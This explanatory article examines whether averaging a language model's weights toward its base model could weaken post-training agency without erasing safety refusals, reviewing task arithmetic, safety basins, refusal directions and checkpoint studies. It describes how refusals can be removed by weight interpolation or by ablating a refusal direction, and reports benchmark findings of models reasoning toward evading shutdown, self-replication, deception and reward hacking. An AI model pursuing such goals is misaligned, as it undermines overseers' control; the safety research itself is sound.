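# Whether moving a language model's weights back toward its base model removes safety training along with agency

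## What diluting a model's post-training means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. Developers train a model in two phases. Pretraining, on a very large body of text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, carries out tasks and declines some requests.

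Pretraining and post-training change the same weights, so anyone who has the weights from before and after post-training can subtract one set from the other or average the two. Dilution averages them, which keeps only a fraction of the change post-training made. It has some appeal as a safety measure because post-training, and reinforcement learning in particular, may be what makes a language model pursue goals. But models also learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training, and a plain average shrinks the whole change.

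### How developers make an assistant

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the weights and data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as code and mathematics, then further training on long documents. The model learns to predict text in all three stages. But the midtraining data included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so a base model of this kind has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text.

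Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining, but developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which describes how the earlier Olmo 2 was trained, this stage teaches the model to follow instructions and format its answers well.

Preference optimisation trains a model using comparisons between answers. The RLHF Book describes three steps in the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): training a model that can follow users' questions, training a second model on human preferences so that it can score answers, and using reinforcement learning to raise the first model's scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the scoring model and trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected.

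Outcome-based reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of post-training. The model attempts a problem, and a fixed rule checks the result, for instance whether the final number is right. People who worry about agency worry most about this stage because the reward depends on the result and not on how the model reached it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers used about 105,000 prompts in this stage and left out the usual KL penalty, which discourages the model's output probabilities from drifting away from those of a reference model.

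The order of post-training stages varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5, another fully open model, as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, direct preference optimisation and a final alignment stage.

Refusals seem to come mostly from the supervised examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 10,957 examples from CoCoNot in the supervised stage and another 2,203 in the preference stage. CoCoNot is a collection of requests that a model ought to decline. This one safety set makes up roughly half a percent of the supervised stage, which has about 2.1 million examples.

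Post-training nevertheless has a large effect on behaviour. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each stage with harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, and had another model judge whether the answers gave substantive help. The base model helped 39.0% of the time. On the Instruct line, which answers without showing its reasoning, the rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% in the finished model. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the three rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. So nearly all of the improvement came before any reinforcement learning, and some of it was later lost.

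The developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised stage. The unsafe-answer rates of these versions on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3%, when training rewarded precise instruction following, to 55.7%, when it used a general mix of tasks. Training on mathematics left the rate at 35.1%, close to the base model's 39.0%. The base model's rate also needs careful interpretation, because the judge checked for real assistance. A base model that rambles or answers a question with more questions therefore counts as safe without having refused.

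### The formula

The post-training delta is the post-trained model's weights minus the base model's weights, one difference for each number in the network. Dilution multiplies every difference by the same coefficient α and adds the result back to the base:

new weights = base + α × (post-trained − base)

If a particular weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.26 in the post-trained one, its delta is 0.06, and α = 0.5 puts the new weight at 0.23. Setting α to 1 gives the post-trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. The formula can also be written as a weighted average, (1 − α) × base + α × post-trained. The operation needs no data or training, but it does require both sets of weights, which outsiders can't always get. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model, has no released base model.

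Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that weighted averages of a base model and its fine-tuned version tend to perform well because fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way and leaves each internal unit in the role it learned in pretraining. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts mixes unrelated features, because their units are in unrelated orders.

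Researchers have already used the formula for reasons unrelated to agency. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, call it partial adaptation. They suspected that instruction tuning makes models chatty and causes them to forget, so they varied α in steps of one eighth for 18 open models and tested each mixture on tasks explained by a few examples in the prompt. Every model scored best below α = 1, and for 17 of the 18 some mixture beat both the base and the post-trained version. However, these mixtures did worse on open-ended user requests. The best mixture for Llama-3 8B, at α = 0.5, scored 3.6 points higher than the post-trained model on the example-based tasks but lost 15.8 points of win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests. Llama-3.3 70B lost only 0.9 points. A drop on AlpacaEval means that a model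 follows instructions less well. It doesn't show a loss of agency, because a model can get worse at doing what users ask and still be just as inclined to pursue goals of its own.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) applies the same idea to the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families, mostly following a curved path between the two models and using the straight line as a check. It focuses on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Post-training tends to damage calibration.

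### Where the idea comes from

The practice of scaling, adding and subtracting weight differences goes back to Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned a model on one task, subtracted the original weights from the new ones, and called the result a task vector. They then multiplied the vector by a scaling factor chosen on held-out data and added it to a model of the same architecture.

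Adding task vectors combined skills. In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, adding two task vectors produced a single network that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised ones. Adding the vectors for all eight image tasks produced a network that kept 91.2% at best.

Subtracting a task vector removed a behavior, and this result is closer to dilution. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction. Training the model directly to get worse at predicting toxic text eliminated toxic outputs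 but also destroyed its ability to predict other text.

Dilution treats the whole of post-training as one task and subtracts part of its vector from the finished model. Setting α to 0.7, for example, removes 30% of the vector. It is less clear what carries over from the GPT-2 experiment, where the vector came from a single narrow dataset chosen because it contained the behaviour the experimenters wanted to remove. The post-training vector comes from millions of examples, a mix of coding, conversation, mathematics and refusal.

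Even a vector meant to capture one narrow behavior can affect other abilities. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction failed to reduce toxicity effectively in Llama-2-7B. The toxic vector shared a component with vectors for unrelated tasks, and removing that component harmed reasoning and general knowledge. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023), which studied models that handle both images and text, identified "weight disentanglement" as the crucial condition for this sort of editing. Roughly, each direction in the weights has to affect only its own task, which post-training runs aren't designed to ensure.

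### The case for dilution

The safety argument starts from a view, held by some alignment researchers, of what RLHF does to a predictor. A pretrained model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. It may well represent agents, since people with plans fill its training data, but its training rewards accurate prediction whatever the text goes on to say. RLHF divides text into good and bad and trains the model to produce the good kind. On this view, the model has no separate planning module to hold this preference, so training builds one by turning parts of its world model into an optimiser, and the model loses some of its calibration. The result is an agent that acts in text and steers toward rewarded endings by any route that works, including abruptly introducing an invitation to a wedding party.

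If this is right, the optimiser is in the post-training delta and the predictor is in the base weights, so keeping less of the delta might make the model predict more and steer less. This is attractive because nobody would need to know what goals the model has picked up, or find them inside the network, to shrink them. It would also take very little compute.

The premise that reinforcement learning turns a predictor into an agent can be doubted. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian update in which the reward acts as evidence and reweights the base model's predictions. On that reading, the trained model is still a predictor, but one with peculiar beliefs. People who favour the agent description can accept the mathematics and reply that RLHF weights each piece of evidence far more heavily than the Bayesian update would, and that "agent" is a more useful description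 of the result. Another objection is that supervised fine-tuning also moves a model somewhat away from prediction, because a model trained to continue conversations more politely than people do no longer predicts the world as it is. If so, the line between predictor and optimiser doesn't fall neatly at the start of reinforcement learning.

Staying near a predictor may not make a model much safer either. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* describes current leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base policy. It argues that the penalty stops being reliable for an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of some trusted policy. If this is right, it is a reason to look for other remedies, but also to be wary of any that rely on the base model. The paper's theorem doesn't settle whether dilution is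 safe, because dilution moves a model's weights closer to the base model's, while the KL penalty measures how far its outputs differ. Not every developer uses the penalty, as Olmo 3 shows.

A model's refusals come from the same post-training as its agency, and α scales all the weight changes from that training, both those that help the model recognise a request for a weapon and those that help it push through obstacles to a reward. The practical effect of dilution depends on how fast each disposition fades. If agency collapses at α = 0.8 and refusals hold until 0.5, dilution is usable between those values. If refusals fade first, the procedure produces a model that is still somewhat goal-directed and will help with things it used to decline.

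### Which model to average toward

Much of the confusion about weight averaging and safety comes from work that uses the same formula with a different model at α = 0. At least three models could serve as that endpoint.

A model's weights can be averaged with those of its base model, which is dilution as defined above. The base model has had no dedicated refusal training, so each step toward it undoes some of the model's own and may reduce safety. Experimenters have measured such losses.

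Weights can also be moved back toward the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small open model on conversations, trained it further on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, and then averaged the weights from before and after that second stage. They wanted to recover reading comprehension and translation ability, which fell as the reward rose. Averaging lowered the reward somewhat, but it gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including stopping early and penalising distance from the starting weights. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar step at the end of a longer procedure. The problems it addresses include forgetting and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring model), and reward hacking is the closest this work comes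 to unwanted agency.

This checkpoint looks like a better anchor than the base for the agency proposal, provided the model had already learned to refuse by then, as Olmo 3 largely had. Its supervised Instruct checkpoint gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time and the finished model 3.9%, so averaging them at least combines two models that refuse. The advantage would shrink or disappear in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, because the stage they diluted included the harmlessness data. Apertus's developers ran two more stages after reinforcement learning, so returning to the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning would also undo those two, unless someone can separate the weight changes made in each stage. Most of this is possible only when a developer releases the intermediate checkpoints.

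The remaining candidate is an aligned model that somebody has since fine-tuned for another purpose. A company might train a chat model that refuses well on medical records or long mathematical reasoning, and find that it now refuses less. Averaging its weights with those of the original chat model restores safety, because the original still refuses well. Latif and colleagues list interpolation with aligned weights among the known ways to preserve safety. *Selective Generalization* includes a related method, Safe LoRA, which protects the difference between base and aligned weights that dilution shrinks. It does this by confining later fine-tuning to a "safety-aligned subspace" derived from that difference.

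Some papers use "initialization" or "base" for a model that has already been post-trained, which makes it easy to mistake a move toward that model for a move toward the pretrained one. Ramé and colleagues say that interpolating toward the "initialization" recovers features from pretraining, but their initialization has already undergone supervised fine-tuning. In the method that Latif and colleagues propose for restoring safety, a term in the update pulls the weights toward a "base" model, which is the reasoning-tuned model they started from. When a paper reports that weight averaging made a model safer, it is worth checking whether the other model in the average refuses harmful requests.

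## What the arithmetic of weights allows in principle

Dilution toward the base model has a single setting, α, which scales the changes from every stage of post-training together. To weaken agency while keeping refusals, a developer needs either the two dispositions to fade at different values of α or a separate coefficient for each stage. Both approaches can work in principle, but whether they work in a real network depends on how changes in weights affect behaviour.

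### One coefficient for every stage

Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages and saves the weights after each. W₀ is the base model, W₁ the model after supervised fine-tuning, W₂ after preference optimisation and W₃ after reinforcement learning. The post-training delta is the sum of the three stage deltas, because the intermediate weights cancel:

W₃ − W₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂)

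Dilution multiplies the left-hand side by α, so it multiplies every term on the right by the same α:

new weights = W₀ + α(W₁ − W₀) + α(W₂ − W₁) + α(W₃ − W₂)

If the weight in the earlier example went from 0.20 to 0.25, then to 0.24 and finally to 0.26, its stage deltas are 0.05, −0.01 and 0.02. Setting α = 0.5 halves them to 0.025, −0.005 and 0.01. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, accounts for a third of the total change both before and after dilution.

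Diluting a model to α = 0.5 therefore halves the weight changes from both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This differs from rewinding post-training to its halfway point, which might leave all of the supervised fine-tuning and none of the reinforcement learning.

### Separation by dose

Even if a single coefficient moves all the weights back toward the base model, two dispositions can disappear at different values of that coefficient. Each disposition has a margin, which measures how far the model is past the threshold where the behaviour appears and is positive when the model shows the behaviour. For refusal, the margin could be the model's score for declining a harmful request minus its score for complying.

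Suppose the refusal margin is 4α − 3 and the agency margin is 4α − 1.

| α | Refusal margin | Agency margin | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | refuses, agentic |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2 | refusal ends, agentic |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 | no refusal, agentic |
| 0.25 | −2 | 0 | no refusal, agency ends |
| 0 | −3 | −1 | neither |

As α decreases, the model stops refusing harmful requests at 0.75 but keeps pursuing goals until 0.25, so no value of α removes agency and keeps refusal. Between those values, the model pursues goals without refusing harmful requests, which is worse than either the safety-trained model or the base model.

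Swapping the two thresholds makes the refusal margin 4α − 1 and the agency margin 4α − 3. At α = 0.5 the refusal margin is 1 and the agency margin is −1, so the model refuses and isn't agentic, which is the proposal's goal.

The two cases differ only in where the base model starts. If a base model falls short of a behaviour by b, and post-training adds d, the margin is dα − b, so the behaviour ends when α falls to b/d. A disposition therefore survives dilution well if the base model nearly has it already, or if post-training pushed the model far past the threshold. More refusal training might help by raising d, but the increase might have to be large. In the unfavourable example, doubling d from 4 to 8 would make refusals last until α = 0.375, but they would still end before agency, which lasts until α = 0.25. Refusals would outlast agency only if d were above 12.

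The arithmetic does not make either order more likely. Finding the order requires measuring b/d for each disposition in each model, and the result for one model may not hold for another trained on more refusal data or with a longer run of reinforcement learning.

### Separation by direction

A developer who has the intermediate checkpoints can scale the weight change from each training stage separately. Suppose two numbers, (safety, agency), describe a model's behaviour, and the base model is at (0, 0). The safety stage adds (1, 0). The reinforcement-learning stage adds (0.6, 0.8), so it makes the model more agentic but also somewhat safer. This safety gain is plausible, because when Olmo 3's developers applied reinforcement learning for precise instruction following directly to the base model, its rate of unsafe answers fell.

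The finished model is at (1.6, 0.8), where the first number is safety and the second is agency. Dilution to α = 0.5 halves both, giving (0.8, 0.4), so the ratio of safety to agency stays at 2 to 1. Subtracting the reinforcement-learning delta from the finished model instead gives (1, 0), which removes all the agency and the 0.6 of safety that reinforcement learning had added.

Whether that loss matters again depends on the safety score above which the model refuses. If that threshold is 0.9, the edited model still refuses, but if it is 1.2, the model no longer does, even though it kept more than half of its safety score.

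The developer could make up the difference by scaling the safety stage to 1.6 times its original size, which gives (1.6, 0). In this simplified picture, separate coefficients can reach any combination of safety and agency as long as the two stages don't push in the same direction. If they do, every combination lies on one line, and the developer can separate safety from agency only by dose. But scaling a stage delta beyond its original size gives the model weights that training never produced.

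An experiment on a single stage delta gives some idea of what happens at coefficients above 1. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which can either write out their reasoning before answering or answer directly. In direct mode, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block that is already closed. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics in this mode with outcome-based reinforcement learning, then scaled up the resulting weight change. At a coefficient of 1.5, 6% of responses contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, and at 3, 51% did. The original model produced the marker in none of 1,260 direct-mode responses, and the reward didn't depend on it.

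Scaling also raised accuracy on competition problems. Training had raised it from 0.17 to 0.43, and scaling raised it to at most 0.72, just under the 0.74 the original model reached when it wrote out its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training had largely reactivated reasoning the model could already do. They describe the scaling test as exploratory because they chose the coefficients and measured the results on the same 90 problems. They didn't test coefficients below 1, which would dilute the training.

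Still, the delta from one narrow run carried a habit that nobody had rewarded, so developers can't assume that a stage delta contains only what they were aiming for. The result also raises the possibility that agency works the same way, with reinforcement learning mostly switching on goal-directed behaviour that the model had learned earlier. If so, subtracting the stage would switch that behaviour off again but leave the ability in the weights, where a prompt or a little further training might bring it back.

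The order of the training stages is another difficulty, because each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Subtracting the last stage's weight changes restores the checkpoint from before that stage, but subtracting a middle stage's changes leaves the later changes applied to weights they were never trained with. The result is a model that nobody has trained or tested.

### Whether the models in between work at all

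Both kinds of separation require that a network with averaged weights still functions. Two networks have this property, called linear mode connectivity, if performance doesn't collapse anywhere on the straight line between their weights.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced the term "linear mode connectivity" in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained two copies of an image classifier on the same data in different random orders, then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two copies. They defined the error barrier as the highest error on that line minus the average error at its two ends, and counted anything below 2% as no barrier. When the copies shared only their random starting weights, the networks in between did no better than guessing, except in the smallest model. When the copies shared some early training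 before separating, the barrier disappeared. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for ResNet-20, while the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%.

A base model and its post-trained version share all of pretraining, and Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why a short distance between them helps. The loss (a measure of error) at the midpoint exceeds the average loss of the two ends by at most

(L / 8) × (distance between the two sets of weights)²

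where L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter, so short moves in weight space are safer than long ones.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that an "instruct" model and a "thinking" model trained from one base must have linear mode connectivity because they share a pretrained starting point. The paper infers this from theorems about fine-tuned models, but post-training can move weights a long way from that starting point, so the inference may not hold.

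Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, doubted that averaging the weights of instruct and thinking models would work, so they measured how far apart the weights were. The distance was 7.9% of the size of the instruct model's weights for Qwen3-4B and 3.8% for the 30-billion-parameter pair, compared with only about 0.6% for two earlier pairs that had merged successfully. The differences were also spread across the whole network. When Lan and colleagues deleted half of them at random and enlarged the rest to compensate, the models lost nearly all their ability to use language. Plain averaging still worked. As the thinking model's share rose, the mixtures generally wrote longer answers and solved more problems, and none of them collapsed.

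This is encouraging for dilution as engineering, but linear mode connectivity offers little reassurance about safety. It rules out a broken model but still allows a fluent one that helps with any request. The usual condition is that the loss along the line never rises much above the loss at the worse end. Suppose the loss measures failures to refuse and is 10 for the base model and 1 for the chat model. A mixture at α = 0.9 with a loss of 10 satisfies the condition, even though it has completely lost its refusals.

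### Whether the effects of each stage stay separate

Scaling stages separately needs something stronger, which is the weight disentanglement that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues identified as the condition for task arithmetic. For two task vectors τ₁ and τ₂ with coefficients α₁ and α₂, their definition requires that the model's output on an input x splits into parts:

output(x) = g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂) + g₀(x)

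If g₁ is zero except on inputs from task 1, g₂ is zero except on inputs from task 2, and g₀ covers inputs from neither, then changing α₂ doesn't affect the model's answers on task 1. The functions don't have to be linear, so a behaviour can fade unevenly as its coefficient falls and still be separate from the other.

The definition assumes that the two tasks share no inputs. This is reasonable for photographs of cars and photographs of handwritten digits, which were among the tasks in the experiments, but it fits refusal and agency poorly. A request to break into a company's servers over several days involves both, and the desired response depends on how they interact. Agency may also appear in almost any long task, so it has no inputs of its own. Refusal and mathematics fit the definition better.

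Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also measured how far real models depart from the ideal. Their disentanglement error is how often adding one task vector changes the model's predictions on the other task. In a CLIP model, this error was very small near the pretrained weights and grew once the coefficients rose above 1. Dilution moves the weights toward the region where the error was lowest, while enlarging the safety stage to 1.6 times its size would move them away from it.

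Separability seems to come from pretraining. When the same researchers fine-tuned randomly initialised networks and added the task vectors together, accuracy across the eight tasks was about 5%, close to chance, although the smallest network had averaged 48.5% on the tasks individually. They also increased separability by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network instead of the network itself. Subtracting a task vector then reduced the smallest CLIP model's accuracy on the unwanted task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, with almost no additional loss of accuracy on a control task. A developer might therefore be able to train for separability in advance, but these experiments used image classifiers, and the researchers weren't trying to remove a disposition like agency.

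*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that weight disentanglement describes a successful outcome without explaining its cause. The paper proposes a property called TFS and proves that any model with this property has disentangled weights. TFS also makes certain weight vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Researchers can check for this orthogonality, and the paper's training method pushes weights toward it to encourage disentanglement.

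Finding right angles between the stage deltas of an already trained model would be weaker evidence, because TFS produces right angles but other things might too. In a space of billions of weights, many different changes can make a model more likely to refuse, so two stage deltas can be at right angles and still both affect refusals.

### Thresholds in behaviour

The worked examples assume that margins fall in a straight line as α falls. This would be accurate if outputs changed in proportion to weights, which is a fair approximation for small enough changes. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this approximation by applying CLIP's task vectors to a linearized version of the network. With all eight vectors added, the linearized version of the smallest model averaged 57.1% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the real network. So real margins probably curve, and two measurements aren't enough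 to predict where a margin reaches zero.

Visible behaviour changes even less gradually as the margin shifts. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open chat models and tested each altered model on 80 harmful requests. As the changes grew, safety stayed at its original level at first and then dropped almost all at once, while general capability declined gradually from the start. The models still wrote fluently after they had stopped refusing. Peng and colleagues call the region where safety holds steady a "safety basin" and found that larger models had wider ones.

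The width of a basin along random directions doesn't establish a safe value of α, because the direction toward the base model is not random. But the basin's shape matches the margin picture, in which a model can lose most of its refusal margin while its refusal rate stays the same, and then lose the behaviour over a short further distance. A developer who finds refusals intact at α = 0.9 has therefore learned little about whether they will survive at α = 0.8. Measuring the margin, for example by comparing the probabilities of a refusal and of a compliant answer, might give earlier warning.

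Reasoning habits also change unevenly along a line between two models. Lan and colleagues found "phase changes", ranges in which a slight shift in the mixture changed behaviour a great deal. *OckBench* (2025), which mixed the same two Qwen3-4B models, reports three stages, with stable reasoning starting at a 60% share of the thinking model. Thresholds like these could help the proposal as easily as hurt it. If refusal and agency both switch off abruptly, and agency switches off first, there may be a wide range of α where refusal is fully present and agency is absent.

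### Elasticity

One theory does suggest that trained dispositions are generally fragile. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that disturbing them after alignment training moves them back toward what they learned in pretraining, because alignment training uses so little data.

The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it briefly. It considers a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset, and a still smaller set of new data that disturbs the model. As the new data grow, the model compresses both of the older datasets less well. The theorem is that the alignment data suffer more, by a factor proportional to

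k = (size of pretraining data) / (size of alignment data)

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens 1,000 times faster than its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

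The proof needs strong assumptions. It treats the model as an ideal compressor of all three datasets at once, so the order of training has no effect. The datasets must be independent of each other, k must be very large, and the new dataset must be small even compared with the alignment dataset. Response probabilities must also follow the same Pareto distribution in every dataset, with a few responses far more likely than the rest. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the main limitation of the theory.

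Their first prediction is that undoing training should be easier than continuing it. To test this, they fine-tuned three Llama base models, saved checkpoints along the way, and collected each checkpoint's responses. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, but some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 versus 0.2327 in one comparison on safety data. The two directions also used different target text, so the difference could be partly because the earlier responses were easier to predict.

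The other prediction is that models with more alignment training should fall back faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety more quickly, and the decline then levelled off. The same happened when they trained models on positive film reviews and then negative ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. It also appeared when they trained on the negative reviews first, so elasticity isn't specific to safety. Agency from a short run of reinforcement learning might be just as easy to undo.

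The theorem and the experiments concern further training, so they don't apply directly to averaging, which adds no data and takes no training steps. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that a disposition that a few hundred examples can undo will also fade early when the weights are averaged with the base model's. The theory also doesn't predict whether refusal or agency would fade first, because it covers only learning to predict text and has no term for a reward.

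*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) allows a rough check on the link between moving back toward the base model and losing safety training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on harmless instructions, choosing examples by how much each would change the weights. The examples that would change the weights most did the most damage. After training on them, the Llama model complied with 15.1% of harmful requests, compared with 4.9% after training on middling examples and 3.2% before fine-tuning. Its output probabilities also ended up closer to the base model's, as elasticity predicts.

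Bach and colleagues then compared the direction of those weight changes with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones, the path that dilution follows. Over all the weights the similarity was close to zero, as is usual in a space with so many dimensions. Among only the weights that alignment had changed most, the changes from the damaging examples pointed slightly more toward the base model in parts of the last layer (0.119 against 0.104 in one part of the Qwen model, where 1 would mean the same direction), but the middle layers showed no such effect. A model's answers can apparently drift back toward pretraining while its weights move mostly in other directions, so the speed of that drift is a poor guide to how quickly refusals fade as α falls.

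## How post-training changes refusal and goal-directed behaviour

How well refusals survive dilution depends partly on b, the base model's shortfall, and therefore on how often base models refuse without post-training. If base models also pursue goals in unwanted ways, no value of α between 0 and 1 is sure to remove that tendency.

### Refusal in base models

Base models refuse some harmful requests. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark to Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, along with a chat version of each. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

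The researchers had each model always produce its most probable next token, so the refusal margin was already positive at α = 0 for about half of the requests. But this depends heavily on the prompt, because a base model continues a document and has no fixed role in it. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given the chat model's usual format, so the researchers simplified the format. They also removed LLaMA's standard opening text, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, in case the base model picked up the role from it. That precaution seems justified, because Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when the opening text was added, though many of those refusals were claims of confusion or inability.

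The researchers also averaged a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, over 32 harmful instructions and subtracted the average for 32 harmless ones. Adding the resulting "refusal direction" to a base model's activations made it refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and many harmless ones too. A direction taken from the chat model also worked in the base model. Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. In these two families, chat training apparently strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had.

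LLaMA 1 was different. Its base model refused about half the time, in short, blunt statements, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction barely affected the base model. In Vicuna, removing a refusal direction reduced its refusals only when the direction came from Vicuna itself rather than the base model. Chat training seems to have given Vicuna a new refusal mechanism, although LLaMA 1's general weakness may explain some of the difference.

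A diluted model should keep a weaker version of its refusal mechanism if post-training only strengthened one that already existed. If post-training built a new mechanism, dilution could leave only the base model's habit of claiming that it doesn't understand. That response is harmless, but the model hasn't recognised the request as harmful, so it might answer a clearer one.

### Base models that have already seen assistants

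These may not be pure base models. Qwen 2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining data and mixed in instructions with answers, so Qwen 1.5 may have had similar data. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. Web data collected after November 2022 may also contain ChatGPT's refusals. If so, the 48% figure partly measures the effect of assistant training that happened during pretraining.

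LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests even though its web data predates ChatGPT, which partly answers the concern that base models learned to refuse from ChatGPT's output. Pythia's 13% refusal rate also suggests that ordinary text teaches some refusal, perhaps because people often write online that they can't help with something. But the evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Qwen and Gemma, the two families whose pretraining data is most in doubt. It's fair to conclude that base models refuse, but there is weaker support for the claim that post-training usually just amplifies what they learned from plain web text.

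Why a base model refuses matters little for dilution, because the endpoint is whatever base model the developer has. The training data for recent base models, such as Olmo 3, includes plenty of assistant-like text.

Developers could also prepare the base model through their choice of pretraining data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes two versions of a Pythia model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were web text for one and safety-related text for the other. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two versions scored similarly on refusal, general capability and instruction following. Identical preference optimisation then reduced refusals less in the version trained on safety text. The two versions also diverged when reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle replaced preference optimisation.

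Two chat models can therefore refuse equally often even though one model's refusals are much easier to disrupt. The experiment disrupted refusals with further training, so it doesn't establish that adding safety text to pretraining would protect them when a chat model's weights are averaged with its base model's. It does make the idea worth testing, because extra safety text late in pretraining would change the base model that averaging moves the weights toward.

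### Goal-directed behaviour before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers have less evidence on agency, and most of it concerns "instrumental convergence", the argument that agents with very different goals would seek similar intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to behave this way. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception.

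Released models usually differ in size, data and capability as well as in reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) applied the benchmark to successive checkpoints of a single model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which reasons before it answers. A judge model found instrumental reasoning in 25.0% of responses after supervised fine-tuning, 38.2% after preference optimisation and 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning. The share then fell to 22.4% at step 800 and 11.8% in the finished model. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% in the finished model.

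This is the opposite of what the case for dilution predicts, at least at the end of training. If this result holds generally, averaging the finished model with its supervised checkpoint could bring back instrumental reasoning.

The numbers are small, though. Between the supervised and finished 7B models, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental reasoning and three started. The paper gives slightly different p-values for this drop, all below 0.05. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 69% of labels on average, and on 55% at step 200, so the peak is especially uncertain. Alparslan and colleagues found that the harmful tone of some prompts didn't explain the pattern, at least in a linear analysis. They also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so if later checkpoints reason for longer, the judge may have seen less of their final plans.

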